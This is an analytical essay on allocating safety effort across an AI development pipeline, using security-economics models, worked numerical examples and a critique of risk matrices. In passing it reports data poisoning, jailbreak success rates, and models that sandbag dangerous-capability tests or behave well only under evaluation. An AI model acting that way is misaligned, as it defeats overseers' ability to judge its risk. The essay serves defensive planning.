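# Allocating safety effort across an AI development pipeline when vulnerabilities are diffuse

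## What is being allocated, and what makes a vulnerability diffuse?

Building a large AI model takes many steps, and a failure that harms people can begin at any of them. The developer has limited safety specialists, computing power and time before release, and allocating safety effort means deciding how to divide these among the steps. If the developer knew which step would produce the next failure, it could put most of the effort there. Often it does not know, and some failures do not come from a single step.

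The *pipeline* is the full sequence of stages from data collection through pretraining, post-training, evaluation and internal use to deployment and monitoring. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a model or its surroundings that can lead to harm, whether by attack or by accident. *Residual risk* is the expected harm that remains with safeguards in place. *Marginal risk reduction* is the fall in expected harm from one more unit of effort at a given point in the pipeline. A developer choosing between a better data filter and another month of testing is comparing two marginal risk reductions, and usually has no figure for either.

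### The pipeline, stage by stage

How a pipeline is divided into stages depends partly on what the division is for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes six stages that overlap and repeat. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) count 32 in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, because they start a new stage wherever different people gain access or different material is exposed.

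AI development starts with gathering text, images and audio from across the internet and cleaning them. The collection may include knowledge the developer doesn't want the model to have, such as virology papers that could make it more useful for dangerous biology. Someone may also have planted malicious documents in it, and as few as 250 can make a model misbehave in response to specific prompts, according to an interim update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Developers typically address these problems by filtering the data, which seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Filtering at this scale is expensive and makes mistakes.

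Pretraining then runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. The model may have abilities its developers did not intend. Its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are now files that a thief could copy. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends a secure computing cluster and tight limits on who can access the weights.

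In post-training, the developer shapes the base model's behaviour, largely by having people rate its answers and training it to give answers they prefer. This stage includes safety training, such as adversarial training, in which the developer builds attacks and trains the model to resist them. Human approval is a flawed guide, and models trained on it sometimes flatter the user. Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues describe models that learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics.

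Evaluation comes next, though it is good practice to start it earlier. The developer measures what the model can do and carries out *red-teaming*, in which people or programs deliberately look for failures. The results may feed into a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system's risk is below a stated level. The particular danger at this stage is wrongly judging the system safe. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. A model may deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, or it may behave well under evaluation while pursuing other goals in use.

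A company's staff often use a model before its release. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack capabilities, internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house for about six months. Inside the company, a model may have access to training infrastructure, private code and the safety tests, and some staff work with versions that lack the usual safety filters. The control at this stage is to limit who may use the model, for what purposes and with which permissions, and to keep logs of its use.

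At deployment the developer connects the model to a chat interface, web access and other components, and gives outsiders access. Some of them will try a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards should have stopped. The usual control is to filter inputs and outputs. Testers report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. What this rate means depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. For models released up to July 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that one class of attack succeeded about half the time when the attacker had ten attempts.

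For as long as people use the system, the developer monitors it for abuse, closes accounts and restricts features. A user who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces is hard to spot. User feedback also goes back into the training data at the start of the pipeline, and Batzolis and colleagues warn that hostile feedback can get in the same way.

### What runs short

The most obvious scarce resource is specialist time. In *The Bread and Butter Problem in AI Policy*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage compares AI development to bread and safety and security work to butter. He thinks development is growing faster, despite an influx of talent and investment into safety. He offers no measurements and is writing about the whole industry, but the comparison also fits a single company with several models and many products. He suggests consolidating development into fewer projects as one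 possible remedy, but he is unsure about it because less competition could make innovation less efficient, and pooled effort might speed up capabilities enough to cancel the gain.

Compute is scarce too, and safeguards use it at different times. A data filter uses a large amount once, before training, while an output filter uses a little on every request. Red-teaming is limited both by testers' hours and by the time it takes to read, sort and fix what they find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one crowd-sourced exercise that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks.

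The remaining burdens fall on users, who wait longer for releases and have legitimate requests refused. A public-health planner and a would-be attacker could both ask about the weak points of national plans for biological emergencies, which is one of that report's examples. A filter strict enough to stop the attacker will often stop the planner too. Closing suspicious accounts can also shut out people doing useful safety research.

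A developer has to divide several budgets at once and can't easily convert one into another. For example, accepting more wrongful refusals does not add a biologist to the red team. The budget that runs out first may differ from stage to stage.

### Three senses of "diffuse"

A *diffuse vulnerability* is a weakness that nobody can assign to one stage in advance. This can happen for three different reasons.

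A vulnerability can be diffuse because the developer doesn't know where it is. If someone plants documents in the training data, the weakness has a definite location, a few hundred files in an enormous collection. But the developer sees only a model that behaves normally until it receives the right prompt, and can't tell from that behaviour that the problem is in the data.

**Several stages produce the weakness together.** Developers often compress a finished model by storing its numbers at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run. Batzolis and colleagues note that some models appear harmless at full precision but behave differently once compressed. The harm requires both the original model and the compression, so testing the original model doesn't reveal it, and the compression step may work exactly as its engineers intended.

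**The weakness moves between versions.** *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used small base models from 25 recipes of pretraining data. Each recipe had three pretraining runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, and every model received the same safety training. Two copies of one pretraining run, safety-trained separately, failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. With different pretraining seeds, the correlation fell to 0.811, which is still high, so much of the pattern carried over. But the best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on its counterpart with a different pretraining seed in only 27% of pairs. The main experiment used models of one billion parameters, tiny by commercial standards, and it compared runs of the same recipe,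 whereas a company would compare successive releases. Still, it shows that a weak point can shift when the developer has changed nothing on purpose.

Different kinds of diffuse vulnerability need different remedies. More searching can find planted documents. It does much less for a weakness that several stages create together if each team searches only its own stage, since each stage may pass its own check. When weak points move, the results of even an excellent search go out of date.

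### What a safeguard is aimed at

The word "targeted" is confusing here because it doesn't specify the target. A *targeted safeguard* may protect one stage of the pipeline, as a locked-down training cluster does. It may also address one kind of harm, such as help with biological weapons, or one kind of attack, such as requests written in cipher.

Safety effort can be concentrated on a single harm and still be spread throughout the pipeline. To prevent biological misuse, for example, a developer can filter the training data, then apply "unlearning" (further training that suppresses an ability the model already has), and later block related requests with input and output filters.

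Safeguards against particular attacks have a different limitation. Adversarial training needs examples of a failure, so developers fix the failures they have seen while attackers look for new ones. The problem is worst with a *strategic attacker*, who observes the defences and chooses the most rewarding weak point, whereas accidents don't target weak points. A separate mathematical literature covers how much this difference should change the division of effort.

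A *general safeguard* is meant to reduce risk across many stages, harms or attacks at once. Sandboxing, which restricts what an AI agent can touch, is a fairly pure example. It limits the damage whether the agent has made a mistake, fallen under an attacker's control or acquired a bad goal, even if nobody knows which has happened. However, it also prevents the agent from doing work that requires the forbidden access. Organisational measures such as protection against disloyal insiders are also general safeguards. Ee and colleagues value them for their resilience against unknown threats, but admit that a framework built on such broad categories makes it hard to set priorities.

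Developers usually combine several protections so that harm requires all of them to fail, an approach called *defence in depth*. Its weakness is *common-cause failure*, in which several protections fail for one shared reason. Ee and colleagues give the example of an American bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, and a single switch prevented the detonation. Against that accident, the four mechanisms gave closer to two layers of protection. Whether the protections around AI models share causes of failure in this way is an empirical question.

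### Where should the effort go first?

The most natural approach is to protect the most dangerous step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists ranking risk-reduction efforts, so that resources follow the ranking, among the ordinary uses of risk management. Leading developers acted on a similar idea in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. Spreading the same staff evenly over every imaginable harm would have been hard to justify.

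In practice, companies often concentrate safety effort on the release decision, testing the model and adding protections before they make it public. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by a research group that itself tests advanced models, sets out the standard objection. METR argues that testing before sale suits cars and medical devices because those products mainly endanger their users, whereas a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may take the weights, employees may misuse the model, and the model may itself pursue goals that nobody intended, during training or in internal use. Testing just before release may come too late to prevent these harms. METR adds that a company can end the risk from public or internal use by stopping that use, but once the weights exist, the risk of theft remains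 even if training never resumes.

METR recommended testing for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, stronger security and monitoring inside the company, and more disclosure. It wanted developers to keep pre-release tests, which it called likely necessary, but argued for these other measures partly because they were neglected. This is an argument about how much risk additional effort would reduce, though METR did not quantify the reduction.

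The law has since moved partway toward METR's position. Delaney and colleagues note that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all address risks from internal use. The two state laws require companies to describe their precautions and follow them, but set no minimum standard. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies the unclear boundary between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" as another gap. It also describes internal use as upstream of public release, because companies use their best models to build the next ones.

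A second instinct is to move effort earlier in development, which software engineers call "shifting left" because project timelines are usually drawn from left to right. Ee and colleagues proposed this for advanced AI in 2023. They argue that early repairs take less work because fewer other parts depend on the faulty one, and they compare a late repair to finding defective steel in a skyscraper that is already standing. Some problems, such as planted data, also arise early. Their suggestions include written safety requirements like those for aviation software, better data curation, and research into safer training methods. They concede that the aviation techniques rely on code that people can read, which a trained model is not.

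They also claimed that policy proposals lean heavily towards the late stages of testing, evaluation, and repairing whatever the tests find. Their example was the set of voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023, so the evidence is old and thin. Their own review of those commitments also complicates the claim, because it found gaps in monitoring and incident response after release, which are among the latest stages. Batzolis and colleagues provide newer support. They mapped provisions from a European law, an American framework and an international standard onto the pipeline. Of the 33 provisions tied to particular layers, 11 applied to data and model development, and ten of those shaped decisions. The other 22 applied later, and all of them called for evidence such as documents, logs or reports. Batzolis and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping depends on judgement.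 It also counts provisions rather than staff or money, so it is better evidence that outside scrutiny leans late than that effort does.

Early safety effort can also do harm. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) raises the concern that safety measures introduced too late may be superficial and easy to remove, while those introduced too early may damage the model's abilities before it has learned basic language. Early mistakes will be hard to correct if early choices are hard to reverse.

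The remaining approach is to cover the whole life cycle. Bengio and colleagues describe developers layering protections over training, deployment and monitoring because every layer has weaknesses. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reach a similar position from safety engineering. They object that safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on the deployment decision, and so treat a system as safe because its developer found nothing wrong at the end. Engineers call an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues also object to a separate safety case for pretraining alone, since the steps in development depend on one another. When several steps jointly produce a weakness, there is good reason to take this objection seriously. But even if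 a single safety argument covers the whole pipeline, somebody still has to decide how many people work on data and how many on monitoring.

Covering every stage also brings back Brundage's problem of spreading effort too thin. Batzolis and colleagues add operations and oversight to their 32 stages and end up with 53 points at which to ask about security or governance. They accept that this is a burden, and suggest that organisations begin with four broad layers and add detail as they mature. They also say that an organisation that skips a stage takes on the risk that stage was meant to reduce.

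## When does theory favour concentrating effort, and when spreading it?

Whether spreading a budget too thinly is worse than leaving some stages unprotected depends on how much risk each unit of effort removes and on whether someone is looking for the gaps. Economists and security researchers have studied versions of this problem for decades, often to work out how to protect company data or potential terrorist targets. A small model reproduces much of what they found and makes it easier to see which of their assumptions matter.

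### One budget, several steps

Suppose a pipeline has n steps, and step i fails with probability vᵢ if the developer does nothing about it. Spending effort xᵢ on a targeted safeguard for that step lowers the probability to

vᵢ · exp(−a·xᵢ)

The number a measures how effective each unit of targeted effort is. With a = 1, each unit removes about 63% of the risk remaining at the step. Targeted effort therefore has diminishing returns, because each unit removes a smaller amount of risk than the one before.

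The developer can also put effort y into a general safeguard, such as sandboxing, which multiplies the failure probability of every step by exp(−b·y). A safeguard that has to work everywhere will probably do less at any one step than one built for that step, so b is smaller than a. With b = 0.4, one unit of y removes about a third of the risk at every step. Both kinds of effort come out of the same budget.

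If each step faces accidents at some fixed rate, the expected loss is a sum over the steps, and the next unit of effort should go to the step where it reduces that sum most. Returns at that step diminish as effort is added, until another step offers an equal reduction. A developer who keeps following this rule ends up with the same marginal risk reduction at every step that receives effort. Because residual risk falls exponentially with effort, at rate *a*, the marginal reduction at a step is *a* times its residual risk.

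A strategic attacker targets the step with the highest residual risk, so the expected loss depends only on that step, and effort spent elsewhere does not reduce it. The developer should lower the highest risk until it equals the next highest, then lower both together until they equal the third, and continue until the budget runs out.

If a is the same at every step and accidents strike every step equally often, both rules lead to the same targeted split. The splits differ when some steps are harder to fix. Suppose a developer has 3 units of effort to divide between an easy step with a = 1 and a hard step with a = 0.25, each of which fails with probability 0.4 before any effort. To guard against accidents, the developer should put 1.71 units into the easy step and 1.29 into the hard one, because effort is more effective on the easy step. That split would leave the hard step failing 29% of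 the time, and an attacker would target it. To guard against an attacker, the developer should instead put 0.6 units into the easy step and 2.4 into the hard one, which lowers the failure probability of both steps to 22%.

### A worked example

The next example has three steps with failure probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a loss of 100 from a failure at any step, a budget of 3, a = 1 and b = 0.4. The figures in the accident column below are for a single accident that is equally likely to test each step.

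| Use of the budget | Expected loss if an attacker picks the worst step | Expected loss from an accident |
|---|---|---|
| No effort | 50 | 33.3 |
| All on the worst step | 30 | 17.5 |
| Equal split over the three steps | 18.4 | 12.3 |
| Best targeted split | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| General safeguard only | 15.1 | 10.0 |
| 1.32 targeted, 1.68 general | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 0.41 targeted, 2.59 general | 11.8 | 9.8 |

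Putting all the effort on the worst step cuts the expected loss there from 50 to 2.5, but the attacker then moves to the step that fails 30% of the time. An equal split does better, even without using what the developer knows about the steps. The best targeted split gives 1.48 units to the worst step, 0.96 to the middle one and 0.56 to the safest, which leaves an expected loss of 11.4 at each.

Against the attacker, a mixture of general and targeted effort beats the best targeted split, which in turn beats general effort alone. Targeted effort becomes less effective as it levels the risks, because once n steps are tied for the highest risk, the developer has to lower all n together to reduce it. One unit of targeted effort, divided equally among those steps, multiplies the highest risk by exp(−a/n), while one unit of general effort multiplies it by exp(−b). The next unit of effort therefore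 reduces the highest risk more if it is general when b exceeds a/n.

In the example, the developer should put the first 0.51 units of effort into the worst step, where targeted effort has a strength of 1, compared with 0.4 for general effort. The next 0.81 units should go to the two steps that are then level, at a strength of 0.5. Once three steps are level, the strength of targeted effort falls to 0.33, so the remaining 1.68 units should go into the general safeguard. If b, the strength of general effort, were 0.3, the developer should never put effort into the general safeguard. If b were 0.6, the developer should start doing so as soon as two steps were level, and could reduce the loss to 6.7.

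A developer with a small budget should therefore concentrate more than one with a large budget. A developer with only half a unit to spend should put it all on the worst step. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker‐Defender Game with Budget Constraints* reports a similar pattern in a more complicated game, where a defender short of money should spend a larger share of its budget on its most valuable target.

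In the a/n rule, n should be the number of weak points that need separate spending, which may be smaller than the number of stages in the pipeline. If one access control protects five stages, those five count as one, at least for the weaknesses it addresses. If the 32 stages that Batzolis and colleagues counted were all level and each needed separate spending, a general safeguard would need only about 3% of the strength of a targeted one. It would need more if some stages shared protection.

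Against accidents, spending on the general safeguard should start sooner. The safeguard reduces the total risk, so it beats targeted effort once the worst step's share of that total falls below b/a. In the example, the worst step starts with 50% of the risk, and 0.41 units of targeted effort reduce its share to the 40% threshold. An attacker would still find a step worth 11.8 under that allocation, so a developer who plans only for accidents stops levelling the steps too early to defend against attack.

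### Controls that need full strength

All of this assumes diminishing returns, where the first unit of effort at a step is the most useful. Some controls don't work that way. Suppose one of four steps is weak, each is equally likely to be the weak one, and a control does nothing unless it gets the entire budget. Concentrating on one step has a one-in-four chance of hitting the weak one, so it leaves 75% of the risk on average. Spreading the budget leaves all of the risk, because no control gets enough to work. With diminishing returns, spreading is better in this example. For a budget of 3 and a = 1, it leaves 47% of the risk, while concentrating leaves 76%.

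A filter for planted documents could be a control of this kind. If it removes 300 of 600 planted documents, the other 300 may still be enough to make the model misbehave.

Repeated attacks can also turn diminishing returns into increasing ones. Suppose an attacker gets ten independent attempts at a step that fails to stop an attack half the time. With no effort, at least one attempt succeeds 99.9% of the time. The first unit of effort (again with a = 1) reduces this to 87%, the second to 50% and the third to 22%. The second unit reduces the attacker's chance of success almost three times as much as the first, because repeated attempts will probably get past a safeguard that still fails often. Real jailbreak attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and many attempts resemble one another. Still, a developer who gives every step a little protection may barely reduce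 a persistent attacker's chance of success.

### Walls and weakest links

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* describes three ways individual efforts can combine to determine a system's reliability, with city walls as the example. A city's safety may depend on the total work put into one wall (total effort), the height of the wall at its lowest point (weakest link), or the height of the tallest of several walls (best shot). Varian notes that many systems mix these cases.

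When a single planner controls all the effort, whoever needs the fewest resources to do the work should do all of it under total effort. The same is true under best shot, because only the largest single effort counts. Under weakest link, everyone should contribute equally, because effort above the lowest contribution adds nothing. Weakest-link systems therefore take more resources to protect, and Varian shows that their best achievable reliability is lower than under total effort. When workers differ in the resources they need, adding more of them makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable.

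Theft of model weights looks like a weakest-link problem, because a thief needs only one way in. A row of filters against the same harmful request is closer to best shot, because the request has to get past all of them. Taken literally, Varian's result would imply that a developer should build one excellent filter and skip the others. That conflicts with defence in depth, and I think his simplification is the reason.

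In Varian's best-shot case, reliability depends only on the tallest wall. The model therefore excludes the possibility that the tallest wall falls for an unforeseen reason while a lower one stands, and guarding against this is the main reason to build a second layer.

Most of Varian's paper is about self-interested individuals, so it is relevant to a company where different teams own different stages. When protection depends on total effort, the person with the most to gain relative to cost does all the work, the others free ride, and the system gets too little protection. When protection depends on the weakest link, nobody gains by doing more than the person who does least. Identical contributors can reach the best level of effort, but they can also get stuck at any lower level that they all match.

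*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) models a system of weakest-link and best-shot groups in which the defender loses everything if it loses any one group. The attacker and defender move simultaneously, and whoever commits more force to a target wins it. In every equilibrium, the attacker goes after at most one group, chosen at random. It strikes a single target in a weakest-link group but has to strike every target in a best-shot group.

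That result depends on luck playing little part in the outcome. Kovenock and Roberson note that in an earlier model by Clark and Konrad, where chance matters more, the attacker hits every target. They also describe a laboratory experiment on a single weakest-link group. When the larger force always won, attackers struck one random target more than 80% of the time. When chance mattered more, they attacked all the targets less than 30% of the time, although in theory they always should. So even in a simple game, a defender can't rely entirely on the theory to predict where attacks will come.

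### Why the most vulnerable asset may not deserve the most money

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models a firm deciding how much to spend on protecting a set of information. An attack comes with a fixed probability, succeeds with probability v if the firm spends nothing extra, and causes a fixed loss if it succeeds. The firm keeps spending until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

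How much a firm should spend on protecting an asset depends on how spending changes the chance of a breach. In Gordon and Loeb's first formula, a given sum removes the same fraction of the risk from any asset, so the firm should always spend at least as much on a more vulnerable asset as on a less vulnerable one. In their second formula, spending z turns a breach probability of v into v raised to the power αz + 1, where α measures how productive the spending is. Spending enough to square the probability cuts it from 0.5 to 0.25, a drop of 25 percentage points, but only from 0.9 to 0.81 or from 0.1 to 0.01, a drop of 9 points in each case. The same spending therefore reduces risk most for assets of intermediate vulnerability. In one of their numerical examples, with $400,000 at stake, the firm should spend nothing on assets with a vulnerability below about 0.1 or above about 0.7.

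Gordon and Loeb's example of a hopeless case is the news that a firm wants to sell one of its businesses. Too many people know, and watching them all would cost more than it was worth. They also mention a third formula with the same property. It is the model used above with a set to α(1 − v), so targeted effort becomes less effective as the step becomes more vulnerable.

Gordon and Loeb also show that under their two main formulas the firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would otherwise expect. This limit depends on new security measures having no fixed cost. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007) says that tests in several settings have at least partly confirmed the model, though the school is describing its own research.

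For an AI developer, this result applies much better to accidental failures of moderate size than to weapons misuse. Gordon and Loeb hold the probability of attack fixed, so neglecting a very vulnerable asset doesn't attract more attacks to it. With a strategic attacker it would, which is why most of the money in the earlier example should go to the stubborn step. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, allow only one threat, and leave out spending that protects several assets at once.

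### Displacement, and leaving targets undefended

When the developer in the worked example fortified its worst step, the attack moved elsewhere. *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006), by the political scientist Robert Powell, treats this displacement as the central difficulty of long-term protection. Fortifying sites takes long enough for attackers to adjust, unlike disrupting a plot already under way.

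Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, study a defender who doesn't know which targets the attacker values most. The attacker sees the defences and then strikes one target. Bier (2005), in a draft report with the same title, explains the reasoning with little mathematics. In earlier models, the best defence was often to put everything into one or a few targets. Bier thinks this is unrealistic because the defender may be wrong about what the attacker wants. Nobody would spend a country's whole security budget on smallpox, however terrible an attack would be, because the attackers might not have any.

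Uncertainty gives the defender a reason to hedge, but not necessarily to protect every target. If the budget is small and the targets differ widely in value, the best plan may leave the least valuable one unprotected. Bier applies this to American preparedness grants, which guaranteed each state 0.75% of the total regardless of risk. An official in a rural county in Washington state complained of receiving equipment that the county wouldn't use but Seattle could have used.

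The model also implies that a target can be too secure. Suppose an attacker cares equally about targets A and B, but the defender would lose 100 from a successful attack on A and 20 from one on B. If attacks succeed 30% of the time on A and 10% on B, the attacker chooses A and the defender's expected loss is 30. If the defender lets B weaken until attacks there succeed 35% of the time, the attacker switches to B and the expected loss falls to 7. This is why, as Bier and colleagues find, a defender may refuse free extra protection for a target.

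Applying this to AI misuse by leaving a minor weakness open as bait would be rash. The strategy requires a single attacker who attacks once and is satisfied with either target. A public model has many users with different aims, and someone who wants help with a pathogen won't be diverted by a weakness that only lets them get rude jokes. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker‐Defender Game with Budget Constraints* also finds that a defender who prepares for one attack suffers higher expected losses when the attacker can make several.

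Bier's result for large numbers of targets is more useful here. If the targets look alike to the defender, each has only a small chance of being the one attacked, and beyond some number it isn't worth protecting any of them individually. The model with a and b gives the same result. If every step fails half the time, a failure costs 100, a unit of effort costs 1, and a = 1, protecting all the steps equally stops being worthwhile at 50 steps. A general safeguard with b = 0.4 is still worthwhile at 50 or 500 steps if its cost and strength don't depend on the number of steps.

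For this situation, Bier instead suggests making attacks less attractive altogether, through better intelligence or the threat of retaliation. When attackers face almost no deterrent, adding one makes fortifying targets more valuable, because the two together may prevent an attack. Once the deterrent is strong, attacks are already rare and fortification adds little. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* finds that more defence can lead an attacker to reduce its effort, or to increase it to make up for the lower chance of success.

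Displacement gets worse when several defenders each make their own decisions. Each one gains by pushing attacks onto the others, so they all spend too much, in what Bier calls a "security race". In Varian's total-effort case, defenders free ride and spend too little, because one person's work protects everyone. A developer whose teams set their own safety budgets could have both problems, with too much work on defences that send attackers to another team's stage and too little on protections that all the teams share. In either case, someone with authority over the whole pipeline could allocate effort better.

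Bier and colleagues also conclude that the defender should announce its defences, since a visible defence can steer the attacker towards less harmful targets. Bier doubts that this holds for controls that can't be divided. If an airline has one air marshal for four flights and announces which flight the marshal is on, the attacker picks another. If it chooses the flight at random and keeps it secret, the attacker has a one-in-four chance of meeting the marshal. Random, unannounced audits of training runs could work the same way. The model also leaves out the fact that some hackers prefer well-defended systems for the prestige.

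### Shared defences

Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, starts with sites where protecting one has no effect on the others. He then adds border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed. The model above makes the same distinction with xᵢ and y. Powell also considers partly strategic threats, such as disease, which can come from an attack or a natural outbreak. AI developers face a similar mixture, which matters because the best allocation depends on the threat. In the last three rows of the table, the best share for the general safeguard was 1.68 units against the attacker and 2.59 against accidents.

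Haphuriwat and Bier (2011), in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, address the choice between the two kinds of protection most directly. They observe that officials find it fairly easy to choose which targets to fortify, but struggle to compare fortification with reducing the chance that weapons cross the border. They built a model covering both deliberate attacks and natural disasters and applied it to important assets in Wisconsin. In some cases, its solution was substantially better than the historical allocation, as measured by the model's own estimate of losses. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how consistent the budget was with their assumptions than of attacks prevented.

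A defence can also be general because it is easy to reassign. In *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026) model a defender who has several kinds of resource and must hold off every kind of attack to win. Each kind of resource may work against several kinds of attack, but the defender can assign each unit to only one. A red-teamer who can test for either biological or cyber misuse is this kind of resource, whereas a sandbox can cover both at the same time.

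Their formula, which they prove exact for two kinds of attack, shows that such flexibility helps when the attacker favours one kind, but adds nothing when specialised resources already match the threat. Suppose each side has a total budget of 2, and the defender has one unit of each of two resources. If the attacker also has one unit for each kind of attack, the defender wins 25% of the time whether its resources are specialised or fully flexible. If the attacker instead has 1.8 units for one kind and 0.2 for the other, specialised resources still win 25% of the time, but flexible ones win about 31%.

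### How well the assumptions fit an AI pipeline

The assumption that attackers see the defences before choosing a target fits a public chat interface reasonably well, because anyone can try requests and find out which ones work. It fits data filtering and cluster security less well, because outsiders may know little about them. The simultaneous game of Kovenock and Roberson is probably a closer match there. Visibility also creates a dilemma, which Powell (2007) examines in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*. If only the defender knows which site is weak, spending money there strengthens the site but may also reveal its weakness to the attacker.

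A more serious problem is that the developer often doesn't know the vᵢ. Suppose that in the worked example it confuses the worst step with the safest. The targeted split it thinks is best then leaves an expected loss of 28.6 against an attacker, and its mixture of targeted and general effort leaves 25.6. General effort alone still leaves 15.1, because it doesn't depend on the ranking. A developer with no idea how the steps rank should therefore skip the levelling and put everything into the general safeguard if b exceeds a/n, or split the effort equally among the steps if b is smaller. The same losses result if the ranking was right for the last version of a model but the worst and safest steps have since changed places. A developer who can reassign effort after each discovery may do better than this one-off calculation suggests.

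Concentrating effort makes sense again when two stages produce a weakness together. If harm requires both to fail, its probability is v₁ · v₂ · exp(−a·(x₁ + x₂)), so only the total effort matters. The developer can work on whichever stage is easier to fix and leave the other alone, though it is hard to notice that the stages interact.

The weakest part of the model may be its assumption that general safeguards reduce risk by the same proportion everywhere. Sandboxing does little about a dangerous answer in a chat window, and an attacker needs only one such gap. If the general safeguard in the example had no effect on the step that fails 20% of the time, general effort alone would leave a loss of 20 instead of 15.1. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the general and targeted safeguards don't fail for a common reason.

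None of the papers above measured a or b in an AI pipeline, and the best allocation is sensitive to both. In the three-step example, raising b from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the general safeguard's best share of the budget from zero to more than half. Expected loss falls only from 11.4 to 10.2, so a developer who has levelled its steps correctly loses little by getting b slightly wrong. Confusing the worst step with the safest would increase expected loss far more.

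## How are risks ranked, and how far can the rankings be trusted?

Concentrating effort requires a ranking of risks that is at least roughly right, because mistakes about which step is worst have such serious consequences. Engineers have ranked possible failures since the 1940s, and researchers have applied several of their methods to AI. The simplest methods need only the opinions of a few people who know the system, while the most demanding need a probability for every event leading to harm.

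### Scores and matrices

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a system part by part and lists the ways each part could fail. It scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often it happens) and for detection, where a high score means that existing checks would probably miss it. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, then starts with the failure modes that have the highest numbers.

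Multiplying the ratings is the weak part of the method. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, and it could be a thousand times as bad. Here are two failure modes, with invented figures, that get the same score.

| | Planted documents survive the data filter | Chat logs leak between customers |
|---|---|---|
| Severity × occurrence × detection | 10 × 2 × 6 = 120 | 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 |
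| Loss if it happens and checks miss it | $50 million | $500,000 |
| Chance that it happens | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that checks miss it | 60% | 60% |
| Expected loss | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of a complete fix | $100,000 | $50,000 |

Suppose the developer has $50,000, and paying for part of a fix removes the same share of the expected loss. Splitting the money evenly because the scores are tied avoids $105,000 of expected loss, while spending it all on the planted documents avoids $150,000. If the complete fix for the documents costs $400,000 instead, the same $50,000 avoids only $37,500 there, and the developer should spend it on the leak, where it avoids $60,000. Both scores are still 120, because the cost of a fix isn't one of the three factors. Ranking by expected loss would also get this second case wrong, so the developer needs to compare the marginal risk reduction from each fix.

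In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the risk priority number in their joint FMEA handbook with a look-up table that gives severity the most weight. That helps with rare disasters, but the table still leaves out cost.

A risk matrix, which is simpler still, is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other, and the colour of each cell shows the priority. In the best-known criticism of the method, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

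A risk matrix with wide bands puts very different risks in the same cell. If "medium" covers likelihoods from 10% to 50% and losses from $1 million to $10 million, expected losses in that cell range from $100,000 to $5 million. A matrix can also reverse the order of two risks. A 51% chance of losing $1.1 million falls in a higher likelihood band than a 49% chance of losing $9.9 million, so it can get the higher rating, even though the second risk's expected loss is almost nine times as large.

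Cox's harshest finding is that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random when hazards become less likely as they become more severe. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, the matrix rates each as low or high, with the cutoff at 0.5, and likelihood always equals 0.75 minus severity. The matrix ranks hazards with one high rating above those with two low ratings, but every hazard in the first group has a smaller expected loss than every hazard in the second. Many AI risks roughly fit this pattern, with frequent wrong answers that do little damage and catastrophes that nobody has yet seen.

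Some of these faults have remedies. Evan Levine's *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012) recommends logarithmic scales, where each band might cover ten times the harm of the band below. Nijs Jan Duijm's *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (2015) suggests plotting risks on continuous scales, which removes the jumps between cells. Defenders of simple scoring point out that the realistic alternative is often no analysis. A scoring session takes an afternoon, brings engineers from different stages together and leaves a record that others can challenge. Cox himself asked for caution and clear explanations of the judgements behind a matrix, rather than a ban.

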